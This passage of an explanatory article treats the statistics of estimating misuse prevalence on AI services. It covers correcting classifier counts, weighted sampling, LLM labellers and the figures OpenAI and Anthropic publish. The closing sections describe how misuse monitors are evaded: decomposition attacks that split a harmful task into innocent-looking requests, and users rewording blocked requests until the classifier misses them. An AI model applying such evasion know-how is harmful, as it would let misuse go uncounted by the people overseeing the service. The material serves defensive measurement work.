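Subtracting f removes the false alarms, and dividing by r − f corrects for the misses. The divisor is slightly smaller than r because each unsafe request takes the place of a safe one that might have caused a false alarm.

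If misuse in the invented traffic doubles to 0.2%, the raw count at the middle threshold is 0.18%. The adjusted count is (0.18% − 0.02%) / (80% − 0.02%), or 0.2%. The strict and wide thresholds give raw counts of 0.145% and 0.28%, and the correction changes both to 0.2%.

Correcting the count sometimes changes it very little. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to find security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. In a test on 200 skills, the classifier caught 52 of 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 harmless ones. It flagged 26.1% of the full collection, and correcting for its errors raised the estimate only to 26.5%. The change was small because, at those error rates, misses and false flags cancel out when about 25% of skills are vulnerable, which happened to be close to the true rate.

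### What the correction costs

In practice, a developer has to estimate r and f from labelled requests, and errors in those estimates carry over to the adjusted count. Lee and colleagues and Dobi and colleagues use the same approximation for its variance:

variance ≈ [V + p² × r(1 − r) / m₁ + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f) / m₀] / (r − f)²

V is the chance variation in the raw count, m₁ is the number of labelled unsafe requests, and m₀ is the number of labelled safe ones. When misuse is rare, p² is tiny, so the false positive rate usually matters most. Dobi and colleagues therefore size their validation set mainly by the number of safe items.

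The next table applies the formula to the invented traffic at a prevalence of 0.1%. The errors are standard errors, as a share of the true rate.

| Threshold | False alarms expected in 10,000 safe requests | Error from estimating f on 10,000 safe requests | Error from estimating r on 100 unsafe requests | Safe requests needed to cut the error from f to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.5 | 10% | 6.5% | 10,000 |
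| Middle | 2 | 18% | 5% | 31,000 |
| Wide | 10 | 35% | 3% | 124,000 |

With a million requests, V adds only 2% to 4% error. The strict threshold, which makes the fewest mistakes on individual requests, therefore gives a steadier corrected estimate than the count-matched middle threshold. A developer who plans to correct the count has no reason to balance false alarms against misses first.

This advantage depends on having enough unsafe examples. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain only about ten. The error from recall would then be 21% at the strict threshold and 16% at the middle one, and the total error would be about 23% at both. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, for example ten items of each kind, to decide how to divide the remaining labels between safe and unsafe requests. By the variance formula, the best split at the strict threshold is about 15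 safe requests for each unsafe one. But a pilot with ten safe requests would almost certainly contain no false alarms, so it couldn't be used to find this split.

Advice from research on common classes can also mislead here. Forman's rule of maximising the gap between recall (r) and the false positive rate (f) would pick the wide threshold, which has the largest error of the three. The rule does guard against a small r − f, which matters because the formula divides by (r − f)². Fiedler warns that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small. One grader had a difference of about 0.09 on Gemma's answers, and the correction would then multiply any error in the flagged share by 11.

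Reporting the raw count doesn't remove this uncertainty, because a developer needs the same kind of labelled data to set a count-matched threshold. The raw count also has no error margin, so readers can't see how uncertain it is.

The correction is more precise for trends than for levels. An error in the estimate of f shifts every month's adjusted count by nearly the same amount, so it mostly cancels out when the company compares two months. The change in the adjusted count is the change in the raw count divided by r − f, and r − f depends almost entirely on recall.

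Dobi and colleagues report Pinterest's uncorrected figure unless the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or the gap between automated and human labels approaches the smallest change they want to detect. In the invented traffic, the first condition would lead them to correct the middle threshold's count, which is already right, and leave the strict threshold's count uncorrected, although it is a quarter too low. The second condition would probably catch that undercount.

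### Too few false alarms to measure

At the strict threshold, 10,000 labelled safe requests have a 61% chance of producing no false alarms. The estimate of f is then zero, and so is its estimated variance, as if the developer knew the false positive rate exactly.

An exact binomial confidence interval avoids this mistake. With no false alarms in 10,000 requests, the 95% interval for f runs from zero to 0.037%. If recall is 70% and the raw count is 0.075%, the corrected prevalence could be from 0.054% to 0.107%. Lee and colleagues use a simpler adjustment that adds one correct and one incorrect judgment to each labelled group before calculating the interval. In this example, it would give an interval of about 0.065% to 0.121%.

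Simulating the uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* redraws the classifier's test results 10,000 times, using the observed error rates, and corrects the count each time. That worked with three false alarms in 94 pairs, but if there had been none, every redraw would also have had none, and the simulation would have shown no uncertainty about the false-alarm rate.

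The adjusted count also falls below zero whenever the estimated false positive rate is higher than the flagged share. If misuse in the invented traffic fell to 0.01%, a developer with 10,000 labelled safe requests would get a negative estimate 9% of the time at the strict threshold, 32% at the middle one and 42% at the wide one. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports negative values for three of the four corrected rates on a film data set, where the researchers had only three labelled examples for estimating one of the two error rates.

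Researchers usually replace negative estimates with zero. This is sensible for a single report, but it raises the average across many reports. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, simulated batches of 50 items with a weak classifier, 100 labelled items and a true prevalence of 5%. With an ordinary threshold, 52% of the adjusted counts were zero or 100%, and the average estimate was 13.4%. Tasche suspected that replacing negative values with zero caused the bias. A company that averages monthly estimates should therefore keep negative values until it has averaged them.

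The correction also can't make up for misses when a classifier with low recall flags nothing, because zero divided by any recall is still zero. This happened in one batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined an automated judge that found only about a fifth of the kinds of failure in a system of AI agents handling transactions. The corrections for other batches were only rough illustrations, because the paper's recall figure was for kinds of failure and the correction needs recall for individual items.

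### Using the scores as well as the flags

The adjusted count uses only one threshold and ignores how far above it a request scored. Other corrections use more of the information in the scores.

Forman's median sweep combines the adjusted counts from many thresholds:

1. Try every score in the new batch as a threshold.
2. Estimate recall and the false positive rate at each threshold from labelled data, and discard thresholds where they differ by a quarter or less.
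3. Calculate the adjusted count at each remaining threshold.
4. Report the median.

The median protects against a few extreme estimates, and the method did very well in the largest benchmark. But it seems badly suited to rare misuse. Nearly all the scores in a batch come from safe requests, so most of the thresholds fall among them. With Tasche's normally distributed scores (means 2 apart) and 0.1% misuse, the typical remaining threshold would flag 37% of safe requests. Even with 10,000 labelled safe requests, the adjusted count at that threshold has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, eight times the misuse rate. Taking the median reduces this error only partly, because all the estimates rely on the same labelled data.

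Kloos and colleagues developed a version of the median sweep called Continuous Sweep, which fits smooth curves to the scores and averages the adjusted counts. It also replaces the fixed cutoff of a quarter with a range of thresholds chosen to minimise the variance. In their simulations, it generally beat the original.

Another approach is to average calibrated probabilities:

1. Use labelled data to estimate what share of requests with each score are unsafe. This relationship is the calibration curve.
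2. Convert each new request's score into a probability with the curve.
3. Average the probabilities.

The earlier batch of 1,000 requests had 100 likely requests (80% unsafe), 100 doubtful ones (40%) and 800 unlikely ones (5%), for a prevalence of 16%. Suppose the unsafe share doubles to 32% under prior probability shift. The new batch then has about 176 likely, 129 doubtful and 695 unlikely requests. Averaging the old probabilities over this batch gives 22.7%, which is too low because a doubtful request is now more likely to be unsafe.

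The expectation-maximisation method, which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published in 2002, updates the probabilities to allow for this:

1. Start with the prevalence in the labelled data as the estimate.
2. Multiply each request's original odds of being unsafe by the odds at the current estimate, divided by the odds at the labelled prevalence. Convert the results back into probabilities.
3. Average them to get a new estimate.
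4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate settles.

In the example, the successive estimates are 22.7%, 26.9%, 29.3% and 30.5%, and they eventually settle at 32%. This procedure calculates the maximum likelihood estimate. Tasche shows that there is only one such estimate as long as at least one item in the batch is more typical of one class than of the other. The estimate can't be negative, but it can be exactly zero.

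The method depends on accurate probabilities from the classifier. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026), which estimates how many crash reports involve animals, summarises a 2021 stress test by Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani. The test found the method dependable only with few classes and a calibrated classifier. Otherwise, it became less accurate and often failed to converge.

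A developer can also correct the averaged probabilities in the same way as a raw count, replacing recall with the average probability among labelled unsafe requests and the false positive rate with the average among safe ones. In the example, this gives 32% in one step. Tasche found that this method and maximum likelihood consistently gave the narrowest confidence intervals, while the plain adjusted count gave the widest. In the simulation with 5% prevalence, the 90% intervals averaged 58 points wide for the adjusted count and 33 for maximum likelihood. Both are too wide to be useful, as any method's intervals would probably be with batches of 50 items.

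### Does a better classifier help?

Researchers disagree about whether correcting a classifier's count makes a better classifier unnecessary. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* found that tuning the underlying classifiers had little effect on most two-class estimates but helped considerably when there were more classes.

*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* explicitly disagrees and introduces a method called Precise Quantifier, which sorts scores into eight bins with equal numbers of labelled items. It then estimates what share of each class falls into each bin, together with the prevalence that would explain the new batch. The resulting interval accounts for uncertainty in both the labelled data and the new batch. Better classifiers gave narrower intervals and smaller errors. When unsafe items outscored safe ones at least 86% of the time, Precise Quantifier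 gave the narrowest intervals of any method in the simulations, and they still contained the true rate often enough.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The benchmark compared average errors and didn't examine the width or reliability of intervals. It also tested tuning, which may change a classifier only slightly. Tasche found that improving a very poor classifier made estimates much more precise, but the gains were moderate once the classifier scored unsafe items above safe ones about 75% of the time.

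Those calculations assumed a prevalence of 20%. The next table also shows results from Tasche's variance formula for a prevalence of 0.1%, again assuming unlimited labelled data. Standard errors are given as a share of the true rate.

| How often an unsafe item outscores a safe one | 20% unsafe, 100 items | 0.1% unsafe, 1,000,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 51% | 77% |
| 92% | 29% | 17% |
| 98% | 23% | 6% |

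The last improvement reduces the error by about a fifth at 20% prevalence. At 0.1%, it reduces the error by more than 60%, because a rare unsafe request provides clear evidence only if it stands out from a very large number of safe ones. A better classifier is therefore likely to help misuse monitoring more than the benchmark suggests.

### When recall and the false positive rate change

Esuli and Sebastiani's main objection to correction was that the rates measured in labelled data may not hold later. This is a serious problem, but a raw count depends on the same rates. If the middle threshold's recall fell from 80% to 70% while misuse stayed at 0.1%, the raw count would be 10% too low and the adjusted count 12.5% too low. If the false positive rate doubled, the adjusted count would be 7% too high at the strict threshold, 25% at the middle one and 111% at the wide one, so the strict threshold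 is again the safest.

The rates can change even when nobody changes the classifier or the definition of misuse. Under covariate shift, the mix of requests changes, but the chance that each kind of request is unsafe stays the same. For example, a new university course might bring more malware questions of a kind that is unsafe 40% of the time.

Suppose the small batch again starts with 100 likely, 100 doubtful and 800 unlikely requests, but the doubtful group grows to 300 and the unlikely group shrinks to 600. Prevalence rises from 16% to 23%. A classifier that flags only the likely group still flags 100 requests, but its recall drops from 50% to 35%. The table compares this change with the earlier one.

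| Method | Prior probability shift (true rate 32%) | Covariate shift (true rate 23%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 18% | 10% |
| Adjusted count | 32% | 16% |
| Averaged probabilities | 23% | 23% |
| Averaged probabilities, corrected | 32% | 33% |
| Expectation-maximisation | 32% | 39% |

Methods that are exact under one kind of shift can be badly wrong under the other. The threshold also matters more under covariate shift. If the classifier flagged the doubtful group too, the adjusted count would be 47% instead of 16%. Under prior probability shift, it would be 32% at either threshold. If adjusted counts from different thresholds differ by more than chance would explain, a developer has reason to doubt the correction.

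*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) shows that the adjusted count generally can't be adapted to covariate shift by measuring the unsafe share among flagged and unflagged requests and assuming that both shares stay the same. Reducing a request to a flag loses information, and the chance of being unsafe given only the flag may change. In the example, the unsafe share of unflagged requests rose from 8.9% to 16.7% because more of them were doubtful. Prior probability shift, by contrast, still holds when each request is reduced to a score or a flag.

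### Choosing what to hold constant

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) groups these methods by what a developer assumes will stay the same. The adjusted count, median sweep and expectation-maximisation rely on the distribution of scores staying the same among unsafe items and among safe items. Averaging probabilities relies on a stable calibration curve, which means that items with a given score are as likely to be unsafe as before.

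Wu and Resnick suggest thinking about what causes what. A disease causes symptoms, so when more people fall ill, sick people should still get much the same test results. But a comment's words cause readers to find it toxic, so a given wording should be just as likely to be toxic even if it becomes more common. They add that this doesn't guarantee a stable calibration curve, because different wordings can receive the same score, and their mix can change.

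They simulated both situations with a strong and a weak classifier. For the first assumption they used score matching, which finds the mixture of scores from labelled positives and negatives that best fits the scores in the new data.

| What really stays the same | Classifier | Earlier prevalence | New prevalence | Score matching | Averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within each class | Strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
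| Scores within each class | Weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave accurate estimates with the right assumption. With the wrong one, averaging probabilities missed most of a large rise, and score matching estimated a rise of 67 points when the true rise was two. The errors were smaller with the strong classifier in both cases, which is another reason to prefer a strong classifier.

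Averaging also keeps the estimate within the range of the calibration curve. If the curve runs only from 20% to 60%, the estimated prevalence can't leave that range, however much the traffic changes. A company relying on the estimate could therefore miss a surge in misuse. One that is more concerned about false alarms might worry more about the other assumption.

Wu and Resnick also tried both approaches on comments about news stories in 2022. They used Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, and paid people to label about 1,150 comments from each of three platforms, all from August 2021. They estimated that 12.93% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit. The weekly estimates depended far more on the choice of assumption than on sampling error. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X appeared less toxic than Reddit when scores within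 each class were assumed to be stable, but more toxic when the calibration curve was assumed to be stable.

In May 2022, Perspective API began giving many comments much lower scores, which allowed a further test. Wu and Resnick rescored their labelled comments and fitted a new calibration curve. The estimates from averaged probabilities then changed little, while those that assumed stable scores within each class dropped sharply. Wu and Resnick took this as evidence for the calibration-curve assumption, because a sudden, lasting fall in toxicity on all three platforms was unlikely.

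When no such test is available, they suggest running two independent classifiers on the same data. If both give similar estimates under one assumption but not under the other, the first assumption is more plausible. Labelling some of the new data would show more directly which relationship had stayed the same.

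## Can a labelled sample replace trust in the classifier's count?

If a company draws requests at random from this month's traffic and reviewers label them, the unsafe share of the sample is an estimate of this month's prevalence. The estimate doesn't rely on older data, so changes in the classifier's recall, false positive rate or calibration curve don't affect it.

In *Quantification in-the-wild*, Beijbom, Hoffman and colleagues (2015) show why labelling a random sample can be worth the effort. They estimated the mix of classes in two collections of underwater images. In the plankton images, the newer data differed from the older data mainly in the proportions of the classes, and correcting the classifier's counts greatly reduced the errors. In the coral images, the classes also looked different from one reef to another, and the same corrections made the counts worse. A labelled random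 sample works in both situations, but matching the best corrected plankton counts would have taken about 150 labels for each batch of images.

In *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020), Facebook described estimating how often people saw hate speech by having reviewers in different languages and regions label a sample of the content people had seen. It reported that 0.10% to 0.11% of views between July and September 2020 included hate speech, about the same rate as in the invented traffic.

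At that rate, random sampling needs many labels to give a precise estimate. A sample of 10,000 requests would contain about ten unsafe ones, and the standard error would be 32% of the true rate. Reducing it to 10% would take about 100,000 labels.

### Letting the classifier choose what to label

A classifier can make the sample more efficient even if nobody trusts its count. The company labels suspicious requests more often than others, keeps a record of how likely each request was to be chosen, and uses weights to undo the effect of that choice. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published the standard estimator for such samples in 1943:

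estimated number of unsafe requests = (1/m) Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

Here m is the number of draws, yᵢ is 1 if the request in draw i is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and pᵢ is the chance that a single draw picks that request. An unsafe request with a one-in-a-million chance adds a million to the sum when it is drawn, and one with a one-in-10,000 chance adds 10,000, so on average every unsafe request adds one to the estimate. As long as each request has some chance of selection, a bad classifier makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, even if it is wrong about every request.

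The simplest design of this kind is stratified sampling, which divides the traffic into groups and draws a fixed number of requests from each. Suppose the company labels 1,000 flagged and 9,000 unflagged requests. The wide threshold flags 1,899 requests, so each labelled flagged request represents 1.9 requests, while each labelled unflagged request represents 111. On average, reviewers would find about 474 unsafe requests in the flagged sample, representing 900 in the traffic, and 0.9 in the unflagged sample, representing 100. The standard error falls from 32% to about 11%.

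The strict threshold flags only 750 requests, so the company can label all of them and 9,250 unflagged ones. This removes sampling error from the flagged group, but 300 unsafe requests remain among the nearly one million unflagged ones, so the standard error is about 18%.

The variance of the estimate is approximately the sum, over the groups, of

W² × q (1 − q) / n

where W is the group's share of the traffic, q is the unsafe share within the group and n is the number of labels. At the wide threshold, 96% of the variance comes from the unflagged group. Better recall reduces that part, and extra false alarms cost only a few labels. Sampling therefore favours the wide threshold, whereas correcting the count favoured the strict one. A company that does both can use one scorer with two thresholds.

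### When reviewers find nothing among the unflagged requests

The 11% depends on a part of the sample that should contain about one unsafe request but has a 41% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the company would estimate a prevalence of 0.09%, and the usual formula would give a 95% interval of about 0.086% to 0.094%, which excludes the true rate. An exact interval for finding no unsafe requests among the 9,000 labelled in that part allows an unsafe share there of up to 0.041%, so the true overall prevalence could be as high as 0.13%.

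Estimates of recall have the same weakness. In the invented example, the company would report a recall of about 100%, 89% or 80%, depending on whether reviewers found zero, one or two unsafe requests among those not flagged. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes stratified sampling for platforms that have to report recall under EU law, because simple random samples could be too burdensome.

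An even wider threshold would make this worse, although the standard error would look better. Suppose the company reached 99% recall with a false positive rate of 1%. The raw count would be eleven times too high, but with 5,000 labels in each group the standard error would be only about 6%. The unflagged sample would almost always contain no unsafe requests, and finding none in 5,000 labels can't rule out an unsafe share of 0.07%. The company would have to trust the 99% recall figure without checking it, which the sample was meant to avoid.

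Facebook faced a more extreme version of this problem, with policies that only one item in 10,000 or even 100,000 violated. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, explain that the company could label about 1,000 items a day for each policy, and that on many days reviewers might find no violations. They therefore pooled up to 30 days of labels and sorted the items by classifier score into five to ten buckets. They then estimated each bucket's violation rate and weighted it by the bucket's share of all content.

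They also added a fraction of an imaginary violating item and a fraction of an imaginary harmless one to each bucket, so that finding no violations in a bucket never made it look certain to be clean. For rare violations, Facebook reported the upper end of the resulting 95% range to regulators. If this method were applied to the two groups in the invented example and no violations were found among the unflagged requests, the upper bound would be about 0.11%, just above the true rate.

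Facebook had previously used bootstrapping, which redraws the labelled sample many times and so shows no uncertainty when that sample contains no violations. In simulations with a true rate of 0.03%, the new methods gave reliable upper bounds once there were about 20,000 labels. But even with 30,000 labels, the average range was 0.04 percentage points wide, which is more than the true rate.

### Correcting the count with labels from the same traffic

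If the company has already labelled a plain random sample, the classifier can still help. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the raw count and subtract the average error in the labelled sample:

estimate = flagged share of all traffic − (flagged share of sample − unsafe share of sample)

At the wide threshold, the classifier flags 0.19% of the traffic. In the labelled sample, the flagged share is on average 0.09 percentage points above the unsafe share, and subtracting this difference gives an estimate of 0.1%. Survey statisticians have long called this method the difference estimator. Unlike the adjusted count, it needs no assumption about how the traffic has changed, provided that the sample comes from the traffic being measured.

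This method's precision depends almost entirely on the total number of classification errors, FP + FN. A classifier trained in the ordinary way to make few errors therefore suits it well, and balancing false alarms against misses brings no benefit. At the wide threshold, the classifier makes more errors than it would by never flagging anything, so the standard error is 33%, slightly higher than it would be without the classifier.

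*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this problem by multiplying the classifier's predictions by a factor estimated from the data. A factor of one gives the original method, and a factor of zero ignores the classifier. At the wide threshold, the best factor is about 0.47, which reduces the standard error to 24%.

The table compares these methods with the same budget of 10,000 labels. The figures are standard errors as a share of the true rate.

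| Method | Strict | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, no classifier | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Adjusted count, with rates from the random sample | 23% | 24% | 37% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 19% | 20% | 33% |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best factor | 19% | 19% | 24% |
| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged requests | 18% | 15% | 11% |

Choosing which requests to label helps most when the classifier has high recall. At the strict threshold, choosing the requests is barely better than using a random sample to correct the count.

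*Learning to Sample* (Walenz, Sintos and colleagues, 2019) compared similar methods on real data, with equal numbers of labels. On baseball statistics and network connections, where the classifiers were good, the raw count sometimes had the smallest error. On Wikipedia articles, the classifier was so poor that in one run it flagged 53% of the positives and 85% of the negatives. The raw count, the adjusted count and the difference estimator all did very badly there. Simple random sampling did well, and stratified sampling guided by the classifier's scores did almost as well, even though it had used a quarter of its labels to train the classifier.

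A more flexible approach is to label items where the model is uncertain. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) combines this with valid confidence intervals. The approach works well only if the model's uncertainty scores identify the items it is likely to get wrong. According to *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), poor scores can make estimates very noisy because they give some items extreme sampling probabilities.

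### Pinterest's daily samples

Pinterest has used weighted sampling every day for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues define prevalence as the share of views that went to violating content, so an item seen a million times counts a million times as much as one seen once. The system draws items with probabilities proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk scores come from the models Pinterest uses to enforce its rules, but they affect only which items the system selects. The constant gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. Items that don't have a score yet can get the day's median score, so that new content stays in the sample.

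Over a year, the share of violating items in samples drawn with this design was 6 to 11 times the share in samples drawn by views alone. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, adding the risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower, but relying too heavily on the score widened it. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, 20% of the sampled items were violations. The interval, however, was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, because a few items with tiny selection probabilities, and therefore huge weights, dominated the estimates.

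In simulations with an outdated risk model, the interval widened by 63% in the worst case, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate. This is an advantage over a raw count, where an outdated classifier can shift the reported rate without warning.

Pinterest uses 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, and can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%. By the same formula, a company with the invented traffic and 10,000 labels a day could detect a change of about 16% if it used the wide threshold to guide its sampling, or 47% if it used simple random samples.

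### The labeller is a classifier too

Labelling on this scale is affordable because a language model does most of it. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) report in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* that replacing the majority vote of three human reviewers with a language model made labelling more than 30 times cheaper. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was also using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content, and that later reports would reflect this.

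But a language model that labels a sample is also a classifier, and weighting the sample doesn't correct its errors. As with the wide threshold, if the true rate is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% would nearly double the estimate, however well the company draws its sample. In the invented stratified sample, a labeller with that false positive rate would wrongly label about nine of the 9,000 unflagged requests as unsafe, and each of those nine represents 111 requests.

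Pinterest tunes its prompts for few false positives, which is a modern form of optimising for the total. But this tuning doesn't aim to balance false positives and false negatives exactly, and a labeller with very few false positives will undercount.

Pinterest also checks the labels against human judgment. It launches a measurement only if the model's rate is close enough to the rate from three human reviewers, and afterwards has people review a random part of each day's sample. Dobi and colleagues use the same weighted sampling for these checks because the model may make more mistakes on risky or popular content. They use the results to decide whether to correct the published rate. If the rate jumps, they rerun the labelling and ask experts to review the violations that contributed most to the estimate.

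In the invented example, experts doing that kind of review would have to check only about ten positive labels among the unflagged requests to remove nearly all the false positives that matter. Finding the unsafe requests that the labeller missed would be much harder, because they would be among thousands labelled safe.

Prompt tuning doesn't always produce a suitable labeller. Tian and colleagues tested several models on adult content that experts had labelled. With prompts tuned for few false positives, GPT-5 had a false positive rate 0.5 percentage points below a single human reviewer's but recall 10 points lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a false positive rate 43.5 points above the reviewer's. Dobi and colleagues got better results by combining three newer models. On one policy, the models' majority vote had a false positive rate 2.7 points below a single reviewer's and recall 5 points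 below. False positive rates would probably be much lower in ordinary traffic, because at least the adult-content test set was balanced between violating and acceptable items and included difficult cases. Such a test can help a company choose a labeller, but it can't show whether the false positive rate in traffic is 0.01% or 0.1%.

Some researchers choose a labeller for how accurate its total is. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a judge to decide whether items recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. It chose the judge with the smallest net bias, the difference between false positives and false negatives, in the worst of three catalogues. That judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which left the overall rate only 4 points too low. But its error rate ranged from 2% on films to 22% on Amazon products, so its false positives and false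 negatives might not offset each other as well for a different mix of items.

A labeller's errors can also create false trends. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million comments on news articles. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 22% of them toxic, compared with 7.6% for human raters. It flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more such words. Replies deeper in a thread address other people more often, so toxicity appeared to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply when measured by the model's labels, but fell by 0.12 points when measured by the human labels.

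Matching the number of flags to the human total reduced the false rise but didn't eliminate it. The standard correction for error rates more than doubled the false rise, to 2.02 points per level. Yue and Vance instead used the model to choose which comments people should label, then used those labels to correct its predictions. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out the rise. A company comparing misuse across products or languages could use a similar design, with people labelling a weighted subsample of each.

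### Traffic outside the sample

Weighting can correct for a low chance of selection, but not for a chance of zero. A company can't sample requests that it doesn't log, has already deleted or isn't allowed to read. Suppose 5% of requests fall into these categories and 1% of them are unsafe, while the rate in the rest of the traffic is 0.1%. The company would report 0.1% with a valid confidence interval, but the true rate across all traffic would be 0.145%. Labelling more of the requests it can sample would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

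A sample can also leave out content on purpose. Torabi and colleagues estimated prevalence only among items that Facebook's automated systems hadn't already removed. That is a sensible measure of what remains on a platform, but it falls when the company removes more violations, even if users post just as many.

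## Does this apply to monitors that report misuse of AI systems?

A raw count could give a usable estimate of the misuse rate if prevalence, users' tactics, the classifier's threshold and the policy all stay about the same. On AI services these often change, and training a classifier to count doesn't keep the count accurate when they do. The figures OpenAI and Anthropic have published also lack the error rates outsiders would need to judge how inaccurate those figures might be.

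### What developers publish

OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations covers three kinds of distress, with one rate for users and another for messages.

| What OpenAI counted | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
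| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI gave no error margins, recall or false positive rate for these figures, and didn't say whether it had corrected them. It did say that its system has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. If a company sets its threshold to allow for this and doesn't correct the count, the count will tend to be too high. For the smallest figure, 0.01% of messages, the false positive rate would have to be under one in 100,000 to keep false alarms below a tenth of the published number.

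Rounding hides changes too. A published 0.01% could stand for anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the estimate could almost triple without changing the published figure. OpenAI expects its estimates to change as it refines its definitions and methods, and warns that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. If a future post gave 0.10% instead of 0.15%, readers couldn't tell whether distress had become less common or OpenAI had measured it differently.

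Anthropic publishes counts of detections. Its Transparency Hub lists 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of child abuse material in the US, for the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. For the previous half-year, Anthropic listed 5,005 "pieces of content". The count seems to have tripled, but one report may not equal one piece of content. The count also depends on how much people uploaded and which detection tools Anthropic was running.

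The figures on appeals are a little closer to an error rate. Banned users filed about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic overturned about 1,700 bans, or 3% of the number of appeals. But the false positive rate is the share of harmless accounts that get banned, and some people banned by mistake may never have appealed.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) presents case studies from December 2025 to August 2026 and assesses how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Case studies like these can show what serious misuse looks like, but not how common it is.

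### Messages, conversations and users

The units in these figures are easy to mix up. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied OpenAI's 0.15% by about 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people. The German technology site heise, in *ChatGPT*, applied the same 0.15% to conversations and got 1.2 million of them. OpenAI measured a share of users, who can each have many conversations in a week, so only the first calculation matches its measurement.

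Counting users instead of requests also changes the classifier's error rates. Suppose the million requests in the invented traffic came from 10,000 users who sent 100 each, and the company flags every user with at least one flagged request. At the middle threshold, the count of requests is exactly right, but the accuracy of the user count depends on how the 1,000 unsafe requests are spread across users.

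| Who sent the unsafe requests | Unsafe users flagged | Safe users flagged | Reported share of users | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users, one each | 804 | 178 | 9.8% | 10% |
| 100 users, ten each | 100 | 196 | 3.0% | 1% |

The monitor wrongly flags only 0.02% of safe requests, but each safe user sends 100 requests, so it wrongly flags about 2% of safe users. The monitor almost never misses a user who sends ten unsafe requests. The second row therefore has hardly any misses to offset the false alarms, and the reported share is three times the true share.

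This calculation treats errors as independent, but many false alarms probably come from the same people, such as crime novelists, so the company would wrongly flag fewer users than the table suggests. However, if everyone sent twice as many requests, the false positive rate per user would nearly double, and the reported share of unsafe users could rise even if nobody new misused the service. A company that wants to report this share should therefore calibrate its threshold on labelled users.

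Some misuse is visible only across a whole conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) studies decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. The attacks in its data have three to 13 parts. A company that counted unsafe requests one at a time could correctly report none and still miss the attack. OpenAI has noted the same difficulty with distress, because the signs can be spread across messages.

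### Does the misuse rate hold steady?

With the middle threshold, the raw count stays within 10% of the true count while prevalence is between about 0.067% and 0.2%, provided that recall and the false positive rate don't change. A single group of attackers could push prevalence above that range. For example, if they added 2,000 variants of the same request to the usual million requests, the true rate would rise to about 0.3%.

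If the classifier caught 80% of the new requests, as it does of the old ones, the company would report 0.26%. But it is more likely to catch all the variants or miss them all. If it catches them, the company will report 0.3%, which happens to be right, but if it misses them, the company will still report 0.1%, with no sign that misuse has tripled. The rise in prevalence distorts the estimate less here than the accompanying change in recall.

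Corrections and counting losses both rely on labelled examples from before the attack, so neither would solve this. The company would have to find some of the new requests among the unflagged traffic. At 2,000 in a million, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged requests would contain about two of them.

### When users adapt

People who misuse a service can see which requests it blocks. Suppose the company blocks everything above the middle threshold, and the people who sent half of the 800 unsafe requests it caught learn to reword them so the classifier misses them. The traffic still contains 1,000 unsafe requests, but the classifier now flags only 400 of them, along with the usual 200 false alarms, so the raw count falls from 0.1% to 0.06%.

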